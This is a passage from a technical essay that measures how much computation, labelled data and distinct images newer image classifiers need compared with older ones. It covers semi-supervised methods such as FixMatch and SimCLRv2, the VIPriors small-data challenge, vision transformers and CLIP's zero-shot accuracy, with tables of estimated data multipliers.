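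In controlled experiments, the reduction in computation depended on the threshold for some design changes but not for others. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models using Transformers and the older LSTM networks. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy threshold and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, because it improved more slowly as computation increased. Removing several improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 left its rate of improvement with computation almost unchanged, so these had reduced the computation needed by about the same factor at every threshold.

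A difference in slope can produce an apparent trend even when the model design doesn't change. Gundlach and colleagues describe a case in which developers train one fixed Transformer design with more computation every year. Its advantage over the LSTM would grow by about 63 percent a year, while its advantage over a slightly simpler Transformer would stay at a factor of two. These figures are for computation in language models, but if newer image classifiers have steeper learning curves than AlexNet, a data trend that starts from AlexNet would likewise depend on how high researchers set the threshold each year.

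When a comparison gives an astronomical number, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* recommends looking at the whole curve of performance against computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) repeats the measurement at many thresholds, estimating the computation needed to reach successive levels of general capability. This requires many models at each level. According to Epoch AI, lines drawn through only a handful of models have occasionally implied 30,000-fold savings per year. Measuring savings in data would require networks from different dates that reached the same score with different numbers of images, and even a handful of these is hard to find in the published ImageNet record.

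## Image benchmarks with few labels

Comparisons of this kind are much easier to find for labels. Researchers in semi-supervised learning take a standard dataset, keep all the images and discard most of the labels. On ImageNet they often keep 1 percent of the labels (12,811, or about 13 per category). The network still trains on all 1.28 million images, so only the number of labelled examples falls.

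### Pseudo-labels and consistency

In pseudo-labelling, a network's own confident guesses serve as labels for the images that have none. In consistency training, the network learns to give the same answer for differently altered versions of an image. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined the two in a fairly simple method. On CIFAR-10, each training step goes as follows:

1. The network trains in the ordinary way on 64 labelled images.
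2. It makes predictions for 448 unlabelled images, after slight alterations such as mirroring or a small shift.
3. If it gives one category a probability of at least 95 percent, that category becomes the image's pseudo-label. Images without such a confident prediction play no further part in the step.
4. The program distorts the same images heavily, for instance by blanking out part of them, and the network trains to predict the pseudo-label from the distorted version.

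Training minimises the average loss on the labelled images plus the average loss on the unlabelled ones, with images that have no pseudo-label counted as zero. Few predictions reach 95 percent confidence early on, so the network learns from easy images first and from harder ones as its confidence rises. The heavy distortion is essential. When Sohn and colleagues used only slight alterations in the last step, accuracy peaked at 45 percent and then fell to 12 percent.

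FixMatch needs few labels but reuses the images many times. Training takes about a million steps, or about 9,400 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. With only 40 labels, the network trains on each labelled image about 1.7 million times. Measured by the number of passes, as in OpenAI's comparison, FixMatch would be far less efficient than earlier methods.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and distillation

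With 1 percent of ImageNet's labels, a network trained from scratch makes predictions too inaccurate to learn from. *Semi-supervised Contrastive Learning with Similarity Co-calibration* (2021) notes that earlier semi-supervised papers rarely reported results at this level because the results were so bad. The methods that succeeded begin with self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns from the images alone. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, SimCLRv2, which has three stages.

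The first is pretraining. The program makes two random versions of each image by cropping it, changing its colours and blurring it, and the network turns each version into a list of numbers, called a representation. Training makes the two representations of the same image similar to each other and different from those of other images. For a pair i and j, the loss is:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

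Here z is a representation, sim measures how similar two representations are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over every representation in the batch except zᵢ. The loss is small when zⱼ is much more similar to zᵢ than any other representation is. This stage takes 800 passes through all the images.

The next stage, fine-tuning, teaches the network the names of the categories in 60 passes through the 12,811 labelled images. In the last stage, distillation, the fine-tuned network (the teacher) assigns probabilities to the categories for every training image, labelled or not. A second network (the student), which can be much smaller, learns to reproduce those probabilities. In one test, a ResNet-50 student reached 69.0 percent top-1 accuracy when trained on the teacher's probabilities for all the images, but 23.6 percent when trained on only the labelled ones.

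### ImageNet with 1 percent of the labels

Other methods differ mainly in what the network does during pretraining. In CPC v2, from *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues, 2019), the network predicts the representation of one part of an image from the parts around it. The more recent methods, MSN and I-JEPA, use vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. In MSN, from *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (Assran, Caron and colleagues, 2022), the network learns to give an image with hidden patches the same representation as the complete image. In I-JEPA, from *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), the network predicts the representations of hidden blocks.

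In *Semi-supervised Vision Transformers at Scale*, Cai, Ravichandran and colleagues (2022) built Semi-ViT by taking networks that had learned to reconstruct hidden image patches, fine-tuning them on the labels and then adding a round of pseudo-labelling. In *MIM-Refiner*, Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (2024) took similar networks and retrained mainly their later layers to tell images apart. All of these methods used ImageNet's own images for pretraining.

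| Year | Method | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 accuracy with 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Supervised ResNet-50, labelled images only | 24 | 25.4 |
| 2019 | CPC v2 | over 500 | 52.7 |
| 2020 | SimCLR | 375 | 63.0 |
| 2020 | BYOL | 250 | 71.2 |
| 2020 | SimCLRv2, distilled into a ResNet-50 | 24 | 73.9 |
| 2020 | SimCLRv2, largest network | 795 | 76.6 |
| 2022 | MSN | 86 | 75.7 |
| 2022 | Semi-ViT | 632 | 80.0 |
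| 2023 | I-JEPA | about 630 | 77.3 |
| 2024 | MIM-Refiner | about 307 | 78.1 |

Chen and colleagues describe their score of 73.9 percent as a tenfold improvement in label efficiency, because the best earlier ResNet-50 in their comparison needed 10 percent of the labels to reach 73.8 percent.

A convenient threshold for tracking the label multiplier over time is 76.6 percent, the score of a supervised ResNet-50 trained with all the labels. The next table gives the estimated number of labels each method needs to reach it. If the threshold falls between two measured scores, the estimate assumes that the error follows a power law between them.

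| Method | Labels needed | Label multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 1 |
| Supervised ResNet-200 | 710,000 | 1.8 |
| CPC v2 (2019) | 250,000 | 5 |
| BYOL (2020) | 83,000 | 15 |
| SimCLRv2 (2020) | 12,800 | 100 |
| Semi-ViT (2022) | fewer than 12,800 | over 100 |
| MIM-Refiner (2024) | 9,000 | 140 |

The number of labels needed to reach the fixed score fell twentyfold between CPC v2 and SimCLRv2, in little more than a year. There is no sign of a comparable drop since, but the benchmark is poorly suited to detecting one. Cai and colleagues did not test Semi-ViT with less than 1 percent of the labels, so its 80.0 percent accuracy sets only a lower limit on the multiplier. Extending its learning curve below 1 percent would give a multiplier of about 450, which is probably too high because accuracy tends to drop faster when labels are this scarce.

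Tests with one, two or five labels per category leave more room for progress. According to Assran and colleagues, DINO, a self-supervised method from 2021, scored 64.6 percent with five labels per category. MSN scored 64.9 percent with two, using the same network size and patch size, so the 2.5-fold saving comes from the method alone. Alkin and colleagues later reached 64.2 percent with one label, though with a larger network. The number of labels needed for similar scores thus fell fivefold in about three years, halving roughly every 15 months.

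AlexNet's accuracy is a much easier threshold. SimCLR had already passed it by early 2020, when *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) reported 85.8 percent top-5 accuracy with 1 percent of the labels. Hénaff and colleagues' results show where most of this hundredfold saving comes from. Interpolation between their scores indicates that CPC v2 needs about 90 times fewer labels than AlexNet to reach 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy, and that their supervised ResNet-200, which trained only on the labelled images, needs about 15 times fewer. Learning from unlabelled images therefore contributes a factor of about 6, and better supervised training contributes the remaining factor of about 15.

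### Larger networks and better methods

The networks at the top of the ImageNet table are far larger than a ResNet-50, so their size might explain some of the gain. Among networks with 22 to 26 million parameters, SimCLR scored 48.3 percent with 1 percent of the labels and SimCLRv2 scored 57.9 without distillation, both in 2020. DINO reached 64.5 in 2021, and in 2022 MSN reached 67.2 and the smallest Semi-ViT reached 68.0. The Semi-ViT score is nearly 43 points above that of the supervised ResNet-50, which is about the same size, although the switch to vision transformers accounts for part of the difference. The largest Semi-ViT has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 12 points higher.

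Size alone might not have added those 12 points. Hénaff and colleagues tried supervised networks of several sizes on 1 percent of ImageNet, and the best, a ResNet-200, reached only 23.1 percent. Even with all the labels, a network of over 500 million parameters did no better than one of about 60 million. The researchers argue that labels provide too little information to train such a large network well, while self-supervised pretraining provides much more.

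Chen and colleagues found the same pattern. Going from a ResNet-50 to their largest network added 17 points for pretrained networks with 1 percent of the labels, but only 4 points for supervised networks with all of them. A pretrained network with ten times as many parameters needed about a tenth of the labels. This somewhat surprised them, because a large network could easily overfit a few thousand examples. They suggested that larger networks learn more general features during pretraining.

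A large network can be distilled into a smaller one for people to use. SimCLRv2's ResNet-50 scored 73.9 percent, well ahead of the small networks from 2021 and 2022, because it was distilled from a network with 795 million parameters.

Parameter counts also don't reflect all of the computation. MSN's best network has 86 million parameters, but it uses patches 4 pixels wide instead of the more common 16, so it processes 16 times as many patches per image. With five labels per category, the smaller patches raised accuracy from 65.5 to 72.4 percent. I-JEPA scored 73.3 percent on images 224 pixels wide and 77.3 percent at 448 pixels, with networks of nearly the same size.

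The Semi-ViT experiments isolate the effect of pseudo-labelling fairly cleanly. Cai and colleagues tested networks with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters before and after that stage. The gain in accuracy shrank from 13.6 points for the smallest network to 8.5 for the largest, but at each size it was about as much as six or seven times as many labels would have produced.

### CIFAR-10, from 4,000 labels to 40

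The standard test on CIFAR-10 first used 4,000 labels, then 250, and then 40, or four per category. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) compared the leading methods of the time with 4,000 labels, and the best had an error of 13.13 percent. Less than two years later, FixMatch averaged 11.39 percent with the same network design and only 40 labels, an apparent hundredfold reduction in the labels needed.

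Some of this saving comes from better training in general. Sohn and colleagues retrained older methods with their own code and settings. Mean Teacher, a consistency method from 2017, then had an error of 9.19 percent with 4,000 labels, compared with 15.87 percent in Oliver and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is the optimiser, the rule for updating the network's parameters. Oliver and colleagues used Adam, which worked worse for FixMatch than an older optimiser.

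Mean Teacher's 9.19 percent error in the shared code is therefore a fairer threshold. The table gives the error in percent for each number of labels, and the last two columns are calculated by again assuming a power law between measured points.

| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels | Labels needed for 9.19% error | Label multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Teacher (2017) | – | 32.3 | 9.2 | 4,000 | 1 |
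| MixMatch (2019) | 47.5 | 11.1 | 6.4 | 640 | 6 |
| UDA (2019) | 29.1 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 230 | 17 |
| ReMixMatch (2020) | 19.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 120 | 34 |
| FixMatch (2020) | 11.4 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 65 | 62 |

On this measure, the number of labels needed halved about every six months. All these networks are the same size, so the drop did not come from using larger ones. The methods also differ more when labels are scarcer. FixMatch makes about two-thirds as many errors as MixMatch with 4,000 labels, and a quarter as many with 40.

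With so few labels, accuracy depends heavily on which images are labeled. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch with one randomly chosen label per category, and accuracy ranged from 49 to 85 percent. When they picked especially typical images instead, median accuracy was 78 percent, and when they picked outliers, the network did no better than guessing. They identified the typical images using a ranking from many models trained with all the labels, so this isn't a practical way to save labels. But the results show that a count of 10 or 40 labels is incomplete without a description of how the labeled images were chosen.

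### Weak baselines and uncounted labels

Oliver and colleagues mainly wanted to check whether semi-supervised learning worked as well as papers suggested. Researchers usually show its benefit by comparing it with a supervised network trained on the labelled images alone. Oliver and colleagues tuned this baseline as thoroughly as the semi-supervised methods, running 1,000 trials of different settings for each. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the baseline's error was 20.26 percent, whereas an earlier paper had reported 34.85 percent. A consistency method called the Π-model had cut the error by more than 22 percentage points in that paper, but cut it by 4 in Oliver and colleagues' tests.

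They also trained a larger supervised network with strong measures against overfitting. Without any unlabelled images, its error was 13.4 percent, almost the same as that of the best semi-supervised method on the smaller network. Pretraining on labelled ImageNet images did better than any of the semi-supervised methods.

A second problem is the validation set, the labelled images that researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, many papers trained on 1,000 labels but chose their settings with about 7,000 more. Anyone who really had 8,000 labels would train on most of them. Oliver and colleagues used a standard inequality to estimate how large a validation set has to be:

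P(|measured error − true error| < p) > 1 − 2·exp(−2np²)

A validation set needs more than 18,000 images to measure the error to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence. The differences between methods were often about one point or less. In practice, a validation set of 100 images, a tenth the size of the 1,000-label training set, was too small to distinguish the methods.

Later papers addressed some of these points. Sohn and colleagues retrained every competing method with the same code and network, as Oliver and colleagues had recommended. They also used the same settings for every number of labels and every dataset except ImageNet, which reduces the opportunity to tune on hidden labels. But their main comparison still had no supervised baseline, and they warn that results from different codebases may not be comparable even when the network is the same.

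On ImageNet, Hénaff and colleagues tuned their supervised baseline and checked that a larger network wouldn't improve it. But supervised baselines still vary a lot. With 1 percent of the labels, the supervised ResNet-50 in the table scored 25.4 percent, while a ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues trained without strong augmentation or extra measures against overfitting scored 12.3 percent. The multipliers above avoid this problem because they start from networks trained with all the labels.

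Label counts in recent work can still omit labels used to choose training settings. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) tries five learning rates and two training lengths in its test with 1 percent of ImageNet's labels, or 12,811, and reports the test accuracy of the best combination. That count excludes any additional labels used to choose the combination.

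ImageNet's unlabelled images also contain hidden information, because people selected the photographs to fit 1,000 categories, so every image is known to show one of them. Real collections are less carefully selected. When Oliver and colleagues trained networks to recognise six kinds of animals and took some of the unlabelled images from other categories, some methods did worse than with no unlabelled images. Chen and colleagues likewise caution that ImageNet is unusually well curated. A hundredfold reduction in the labels needed on ImageNet may therefore be much smaller on unsorted images.

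### Recent use of the benchmarks

Researchers still use the test with 1 percent of ImageNet's labels, but often to compare pretraining methods on small networks rather than to set an overall record. The 2026 paper on a multi-task objective used a ResNet-50 and improved on BYOL, a method from 2020. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning As Neural Manifold Packing* (2025) lists scores between 42.6 and 49.8 percent for six established methods. All six are below the 53.2 percent BYOL reached with a ResNet-50 in 2020, probably because pretraining was much shorter.

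Comparisons between networks of the same size suggest that small ones have improved only slowly since 2021. In *Learning from Memory* (2024), a new pretraining method beat DINO by 0.9 to 1.4 points on a small vision transformer with 1 percent of the labels. On a network about four times larger, it gained 4.2 points in one test.

On CIFAR-10, *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) tested how many labels a simple classifier needs on top of a network pretrained with SimCLR's method. About 2,000 labels gave 90.1 percent accuracy. Adding the remaining 48,000 made almost no difference because the pretrained network, which the researchers deliberately left unchanged, limited accuracy. FixMatch had reached 94.9 percent with 250 labels six years earlier.

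In *SemiOccam*, Yann, Zhang and Xing (2025) reported over 95 percent accuracy on two image datasets with four labels per category, after minutes of training. Such short training suggests that their network had already learned from other images. If so, the result doesn't belong in the same series as FixMatch's. They also found that duplicate images in STL-10, another popular semi-supervised benchmark, leaked information, and they released a cleaned version.

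Much of the field now starts from networks pretrained on millions of images from outside the task. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) reports that unlabelled images from the task itself can still help such networks, but only with methods adapted to pretrained networks. Pretraining on outside images doesn't always give better results. With one label per ImageNet category, Alkin and colleagues reached 64.2 percent using only ImageNet images, compared with 63.6 percent for a network pretrained on about 2,000 times as many images.

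## Image classifiers trained from scratch on small datasets

The strictest way to measure data efficiency is to limit the number of distinct images and ban unlabelled images, pretrained networks and outside data. From 2020 to 2022, a team led by researchers at Delft University of Technology ran a yearly ImageNet competition with these rules as part of a workshop called VIPriors, short for "visual inductive priors". An inductive prior, or inductive bias, is an assumption built into a learning method, for example that a cat is still a cat in another corner of the picture. The organisers hoped entrants would invent better assumptions to make up for the lack of data.

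The training set had 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, about 4 percent of the full set. Another 50 per category were provided for validation, but Luo, Li and Zhang trained on both sets in *A Technical Report for VIPriors Image Classification Challenge* (2020), and at least two teams did the same in 2021. These entries therefore used 100,000 labelled images, about 8 percent of ImageNet.

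Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors*, list the results for all three years.

| Year | Winner's top-1 accuracy | Second place | Networks in the winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 73.1 | 70.2 | Six, from three families of designs |
| 2021 | 75.5 | 75.2 | Several "expert" networks sharing their first layers |
| 2022 | 78.7 | 77.9 | Five different designs |

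The organisers' own baseline scored 31.2 percent. The winners relied mainly on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, and heavy augmentation. Nearly all entrants used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels, and AutoAugment, which applies combinations of distortions that an automated search found to work well. New inductive priors had almost no role, though some winners used an existing one, BlurPool, which makes a network's output less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

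The 2022 winner scored higher than a ResNet-50 trained on all 1.28 million images, which reaches 76.6 percent. If the winning team trained on 100,000 images, the data multiplier is about 13, although this compares an ensemble with a single network. Bruintjes and colleagues focus more on the gap of around 15 points between their winners and the leaders on the corresponding large benchmarks. But the leading ImageNet systems were pretrained on huge outside collections, so having fewer ImageNet images explains only part of that gap.

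### Better learning or more computation

Barz, Brigato and colleagues (2021) deliberately used only standard methods in their entry, *A Strong Baseline for the VIPriors Data-Efficient Image Classification Challenge*. They tried 200 combinations of settings for a ResNeXt-101 and added the usual competition tricks. This scored 69.7 percent, better than half of the submissions. They also measured how much each step contributed to the score.

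| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training on the validation images as well | 10 |
| Averaging predictions over 30 versions of each test image | 5 |
| A ResNeXt-101 instead of a ResNet-50 | 3.6 |
| An ensemble of 20 networks | 3.6 |
| Training for twice as long | 0.5 |

These add up to about 23 of the 38 points between the organisers' baseline and the final score. Most of the rest presumably comes from tuning and augmentation, since the organisers had not tuned their baseline.

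The largest gain came from doubling the data. It implies a learning curve with an exponent of about 0.33, close to the 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured for ResNets. This curve can be used to convert the other gains into equivalent amounts of training data. Averaging predictions over multiple versions of each image and multiple networks raised accuracy from 61.2 to 69.7 percent, about as much as doubling the number of training images would. This takes 20 times as much training and 600 network runs per prediction instead of one.

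By the same conversion, the winners' improvement between 2020 and 2022 is also equivalent to roughly doubling the data. More computation can't easily explain all of that improvement, because the 2020 winner already combined six networks. Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues (2023) report in *VIPriors 3* that the 2022 runner-up combined only two and still scored almost 5 points more than the 2020 winner. Its two networks were newer designs, and distillation was one of the team's main techniques.

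Still, three winning scores are a poor basis for a trend. The team that won in 2022 had scored 68.6 percent the year before, and a gain of 10 points in one year reflects the effort put into an entry more than the state of the field. Bruintjes and colleagues also suspect that some competitors registered several accounts to get around the limit on test submissions. They suggest that a future competition could limit energy use as well as data, which would make large ensembles less attractive.

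### Tuned standard classifiers

Many papers on small datasets compare a new method with an untuned standard classifier, as did the semi-supervised papers that Oliver and colleagues examined. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) compared a tuned standard classifier with eight specialised methods published at leading venues between 2017 and 2021. They used six datasets that included everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images, and tuned every method, including the standard classifier, separately on each dataset.

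The standard classifier beat seven of the eight specialised methods and performed about as well as the eighth, although only its learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty that keeps the parameters small) were adjusted. A follow-up, *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022), reviews the literature and uses a benchmark of five datasets. It finds that the usual default settings are inadequate when data is scarce, and that standard classifiers then need stronger measures against overfitting.

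Trends drawn from published scores can therefore overstate progress unless old methods are retrained as carefully as new ones. If every paper beats an untuned baseline, the literature will show steady gains even if no method improves on a well-tuned classifier from years earlier. The VIPriors baseline provides an estimate of the size of this effect. Without the extra validation images, Barz and colleagues' single network would have scored about 51 percent, against 31.2 percent for the organisers' baseline. On the learning curve above, that difference looks like a data multiplier of between 2 and 3, although it required no new method.

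### The 1989 digit recogniser

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with fewer than 10,000 parameters to read handwritten digits from postal codes. They used 7,291 training images, each 16 pixels square, and the network misread 5.0 percent of the 2,007 test digits. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and then modernised it step by step. The original images seem to be lost, so he took the same number of digits from a later collection, MNIST, and shrank them.

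| Version, each including the changes above it | Passes | Test error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09 |
| Modern loss function for classification | 23 | 4.38 |
| Modern optimiser (AdamW) | 23 | 3.59 |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19 |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 1.59 |

Modern techniques cut the error by about 60 percent on the same data. The largest single improvement came from randomly shifting the images, which uses people's existing knowledge that a digit stays the same when it moves slightly. The modernised network needed more than three times as many passes through the training data as the original.

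Karpathy also trained both versions on 50,000 digits, and the error was 2.74 percent with the 1989 methods and 1.25 percent with the modern ones. The modern methods did better with 7,291 digits than the old ones did with 50,000, so the data multiplier is above 6.8 at an error of 2.74 percent. Over 33 years, that is a halving time of at most 12 years. The true time could be much shorter, because he did not test how few digits the modern version needs to reach 2.74 percent.

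There may be no multiplier for an error of 1.59 percent, because the 1989 version probably couldn't reach that score with any amount of data. When trained on 50,000 digits, it still got 2 percent of them wrong. The small differences at the end of the series are uncertain, because an error of 1.59 percent is only 32 mistakes and Karpathy judged each change on the same test digits.

Karpathy built a tiny vision transformer about the same size as the 1989 network, but this modern design could not match the older one.

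### Vision transformers on small training sets

AlexNet, the ResNets and the 1989 network are all convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer responds only to a small area of the image, and the same parameters apply everywhere, so a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. A vision transformer also uses the same parameters for every patch, but even its first layer can combine information from patches anywhere in the image, so it has to learn from examples that nearby patches usually matter most.

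d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, describe this as a trade-off. The assumptions behind convolution guarantee decent results with little data, but they can hold a network back when data is plentiful. The first vision transformer, ViT (2020), needed pretraining on a vast outside dataset to match convolutional networks. DeiT, the "data-efficient" version that followed within months, kept essentially the same design but used a better training recipe, with carefully chosen augmentation, learning-rate schedule and measures against overfitting. With ImageNet alone it reached 81.8 percent top-1 accuracy. It did better still when it also learned from the predictions of a convolutional network, which passes on some of that network's preference for nearby patches.

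DeiT's recipe closed the gap on the full dataset but not on small subsets of it. The table shows top-1 accuracies, with the supervised ResNet-200's scores taken from Hénaff and colleagues and the others from d'Ascoli and colleagues.

| Share of ImageNet | DeiT-S | ConViT-S | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 34.8 | 47.8 | 50.6 |
| 10 percent | 48.0 | 59.6 | 62.5 |
| 50 percent | 74.6 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
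| 100 percent | 79.9 | 81.4 | 80.2 |

The small DeiT and the older ResNet-200 score almost the same when trained on all the images, but the DeiT is 16 points behind when trained on 5 percent of them. The DeiT's learning curve is steeper, with an average exponent of 0.39 compared with 0.31 for the ResNet, so the newer design changes the curve's slope as well as its height. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because Hénaff and colleagues tuned the ResNet for small amounts of data, while d'Ascoli and colleagues kept the settings that DeiT's developers had chosen for the full dataset.

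The comparison with ConViT is better controlled because both transformers used the same settings. ConViT is a DeiT in which most of the attention layers, which let image patches use information from one another, start out imitating convolution. Training can then move these layers away from convolution where that helps. ConViT scored 13 points higher than DeiT with 5 percent of the images, but only 1.5 points higher with all of them.

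In another test, with slightly larger networks, d'Ascoli and colleagues froze these layers, so they remained random convolutions. The network with frozen layers beat an ordinary DeiT by 6.5 points with 10 percent of the data and almost equalled it with the full set. They also found that an ordinary DeiT's attention becomes more local early in training, so it seems to use some of its data to learn the locality that a convolutional network has from the start.

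The gap is just as clear with 50 images per category. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2nd Place Solution for ICCV2021 VIPriors Image Classification Challenge*, tried several designs with basic measures against overfitting. A ResNet-50 scored 40.9 percent and an EfficientNet-b4 49.4, while the newer Swin Transformer scored 26.4. Bruintjes and colleagues credit transformers with a part in the top three entries of 2022. Their example, ConvNeXt, is a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, but the third-placed team did include CoAtNet, a hybrid of the two.

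### How many images it takes to match AlexNet

These learning curves also show how many distinct images a newer network needs to match AlexNet, which OpenAI's comparison left open. The table gives estimates for AlexNet's 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy and for a ResNet-50's 76.6 percent top-1 accuracy, again assuming a power law between measured points. The multipliers in brackets are relative to the full 1.28 million images.

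| Network | Images to match AlexNet | Images to match ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200, tuned for small data | 84,000 (15) | 710,000 (1.8) |
| ConViT-S | 116,000 (11) | 530,000 (2.4) |
| DeiT-S | 207,000 (6) | 820,000 (1.6) |

The ResNet-50 needs a similar number of images to match AlexNet. Chen and colleagues trained one on 10 percent of ImageNet and got 56.4 percent top-1 accuracy. AlexNet's score corresponds to about 56 percent top-1 on the ResNet-200's curve, so a ResNet-50 needs about 128,000 images to reach it. This is close to the 145,000 extrapolated earlier from Hestness and colleagues' power law, but only a quarter of what Epoch's fitted trend implies.

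The training data needed fell fifteenfold in the seven years from AlexNet to Hénaff and colleagues' ResNet-200, which means it halved about every 21 months. This is a little faster than the 28 months implied by Epoch's coefficients, but it depends on one carefully tuned network. Using the newer DeiT instead would give a much slower trend. At the harder threshold, all the reductions are small and the ranking changes, with ConViT ahead of the ResNet-200.

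Ensembles would do better than single networks. Barz and colleagues' single network scored 61 percent top-1 with 100,000 images, and the 2022 VIPriors winner scored 78.7 percent, so an entry of that quality would probably still match AlexNet with fewer than 50,000 images. That would be a more than 25-fold reduction in training data, achieved partly by using far more computation.

Even the single networks used extra training to make up for having less data. D'Ascoli and colleagues repeated the smaller sets more often, up to 6,000 passes for 5 percent of ImageNet, so that every network processed the same total number of images. That total was about 384 million, counting repeats, compared with 115 million for AlexNet.

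The AlexNet baseline is uncertain too, as it was for the pass counts. If AlexNet would have scored almost as well with half the images, a slightly lower threshold would roughly halve all the multipliers. AlexNet might also do better with modern augmentation and tuning, in which case some of the reduction in data comes from the training recipe rather than the newer designs.

To measure the saving properly, researchers would retrain one leading network from each year since 2012, including AlexNet, on random subsets of ImageNet that halve in size from 1.28 million images to about 10,000. They would tune every network equally thoroughly at every size and count the validation images as data. They would repeat the runs on small subsets with different random selections, and score single networks on one crop per test image. Training each network with both its original recipe and a current one would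 separate progress in network design from progress in training methods. Fixing the computation for each run, then repeating the series with a larger budget, would show how much of the saving in images comes from extra computation.

### One example per category

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2021) involves even fewer examples. It concerns the best accuracy in one-shot classification on miniImageNet by a model trained without extra data, and is due to resolve on 13 December 2026. MiniImageNet has 100 ImageNet categories with 600 images each. In the usual test, a network is given one labelled image from each of five new categories and has to sort further images among them, so guessing would score 20 percent.

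The median prediction from 36 forecasters was 91.0 percent, and half of the predictions were between 89.0 and 93.7 percent. The forecasters gave a 21 percent chance of a score above 94 percent. Forecasting closed in April 2025.

"One-shot" describes only the new categories. Before the test, the network normally trains on 38,400 labelled images from 64 other miniImageNet categories, and the ban on extra data does not cover these images. One-shot miniImageNet therefore uses about as much data in total as the official VIPriors training set contains, but with far fewer categories to tell apart.

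## Image classifiers pretrained on outside data

Without outside data, the best single networks need about a fifteenth as many images as AlexNet needed. Networks pretrained on outside data can now reach a good score with no labelled ImageNet images, but they train on far more images in total.

OpenAI's CLIP was the first model to match the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. It trained instead on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that CLIP classified ImageNet photographs with 76.2 percent top-1 accuracy. The only earlier attempt of this kind that they knew of, from 2017, scored 11.5 percent.

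The table compares three ways of reaching about the same score. SimCLRv2 is the method that pretrains on ImageNet's own images.

| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Labelled ImageNet images | Distinct images in total | Images processed, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 1.28 million | 1.28 million | about 115 million |
| SimCLRv2 (2020) | 76.6 | 12,811 | 1.28 million | over 1 billion |
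| CLIP (2021) | 76.2 | 0 | 400 million | 12.8 billion |

From the first row to the last, the number of labels drops to zero, the number of distinct images increases about 300-fold, and the number of images processed increases about 110-fold. Radford and colleagues calculate that CLIP's training would take 405 years at one image per second.

### How zero-shot classification works

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length. Each training step takes 32,768 images and their texts and measures the similarity between every image and every text. Training raises the similarity for the true pairs and lowers it for all the others. The loss has much the same form as SimCLR's, but it pairs each image with its text instead of with another version of the same image.

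Classifying a photograph then takes three steps:

1. The text encoder processes a sentence such as "A photo of a goldfish" for each of the 1,000 categories.
2. The image encoder processes the photograph.
3. The program picks the category whose sentence is most similar to the photograph.

Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the benchmark. Putting the category name in a sentence, instead of using it alone, raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5. Some names are ambiguous on their own. For example, ImageNet has separate categories for construction cranes and the birds called cranes.

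CLIP's results count as "zero-shot" even if its training set included pictures of the categories it was tested on. To build that set, the researchers searched for image-text pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. The list included the entries of WordNet, the lexical database that ImageNet's categories come from, so CLIP may have trained on more pictures of some categories than the roughly 1,300 per category in ImageNet. The researchers also checked CLIP's accuracy on full validation sets many times while developing it, so the labels in those sets had some influence on the result. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic for a true zero-shot test.

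### How many labels it is worth

Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled examples per category a classifier needs to match zero-shot CLIP, which uses only the category names. They kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained a simple linear classifier on its outputs, using 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples per category, as well as the full training set. They then interpolated between the results to get their estimate.

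On ImageNet, a classifier needed 16 labelled examples per category, or 16,000 in total, to match the zero-shot classifier. Across all the datasets tested, the median was 5.4 per category and the mean 20.8, with a range from less than 1 to 184. For flower species and one set of satellite images, a classifier trained on one labelled example per category beat the zero-shot classifier.

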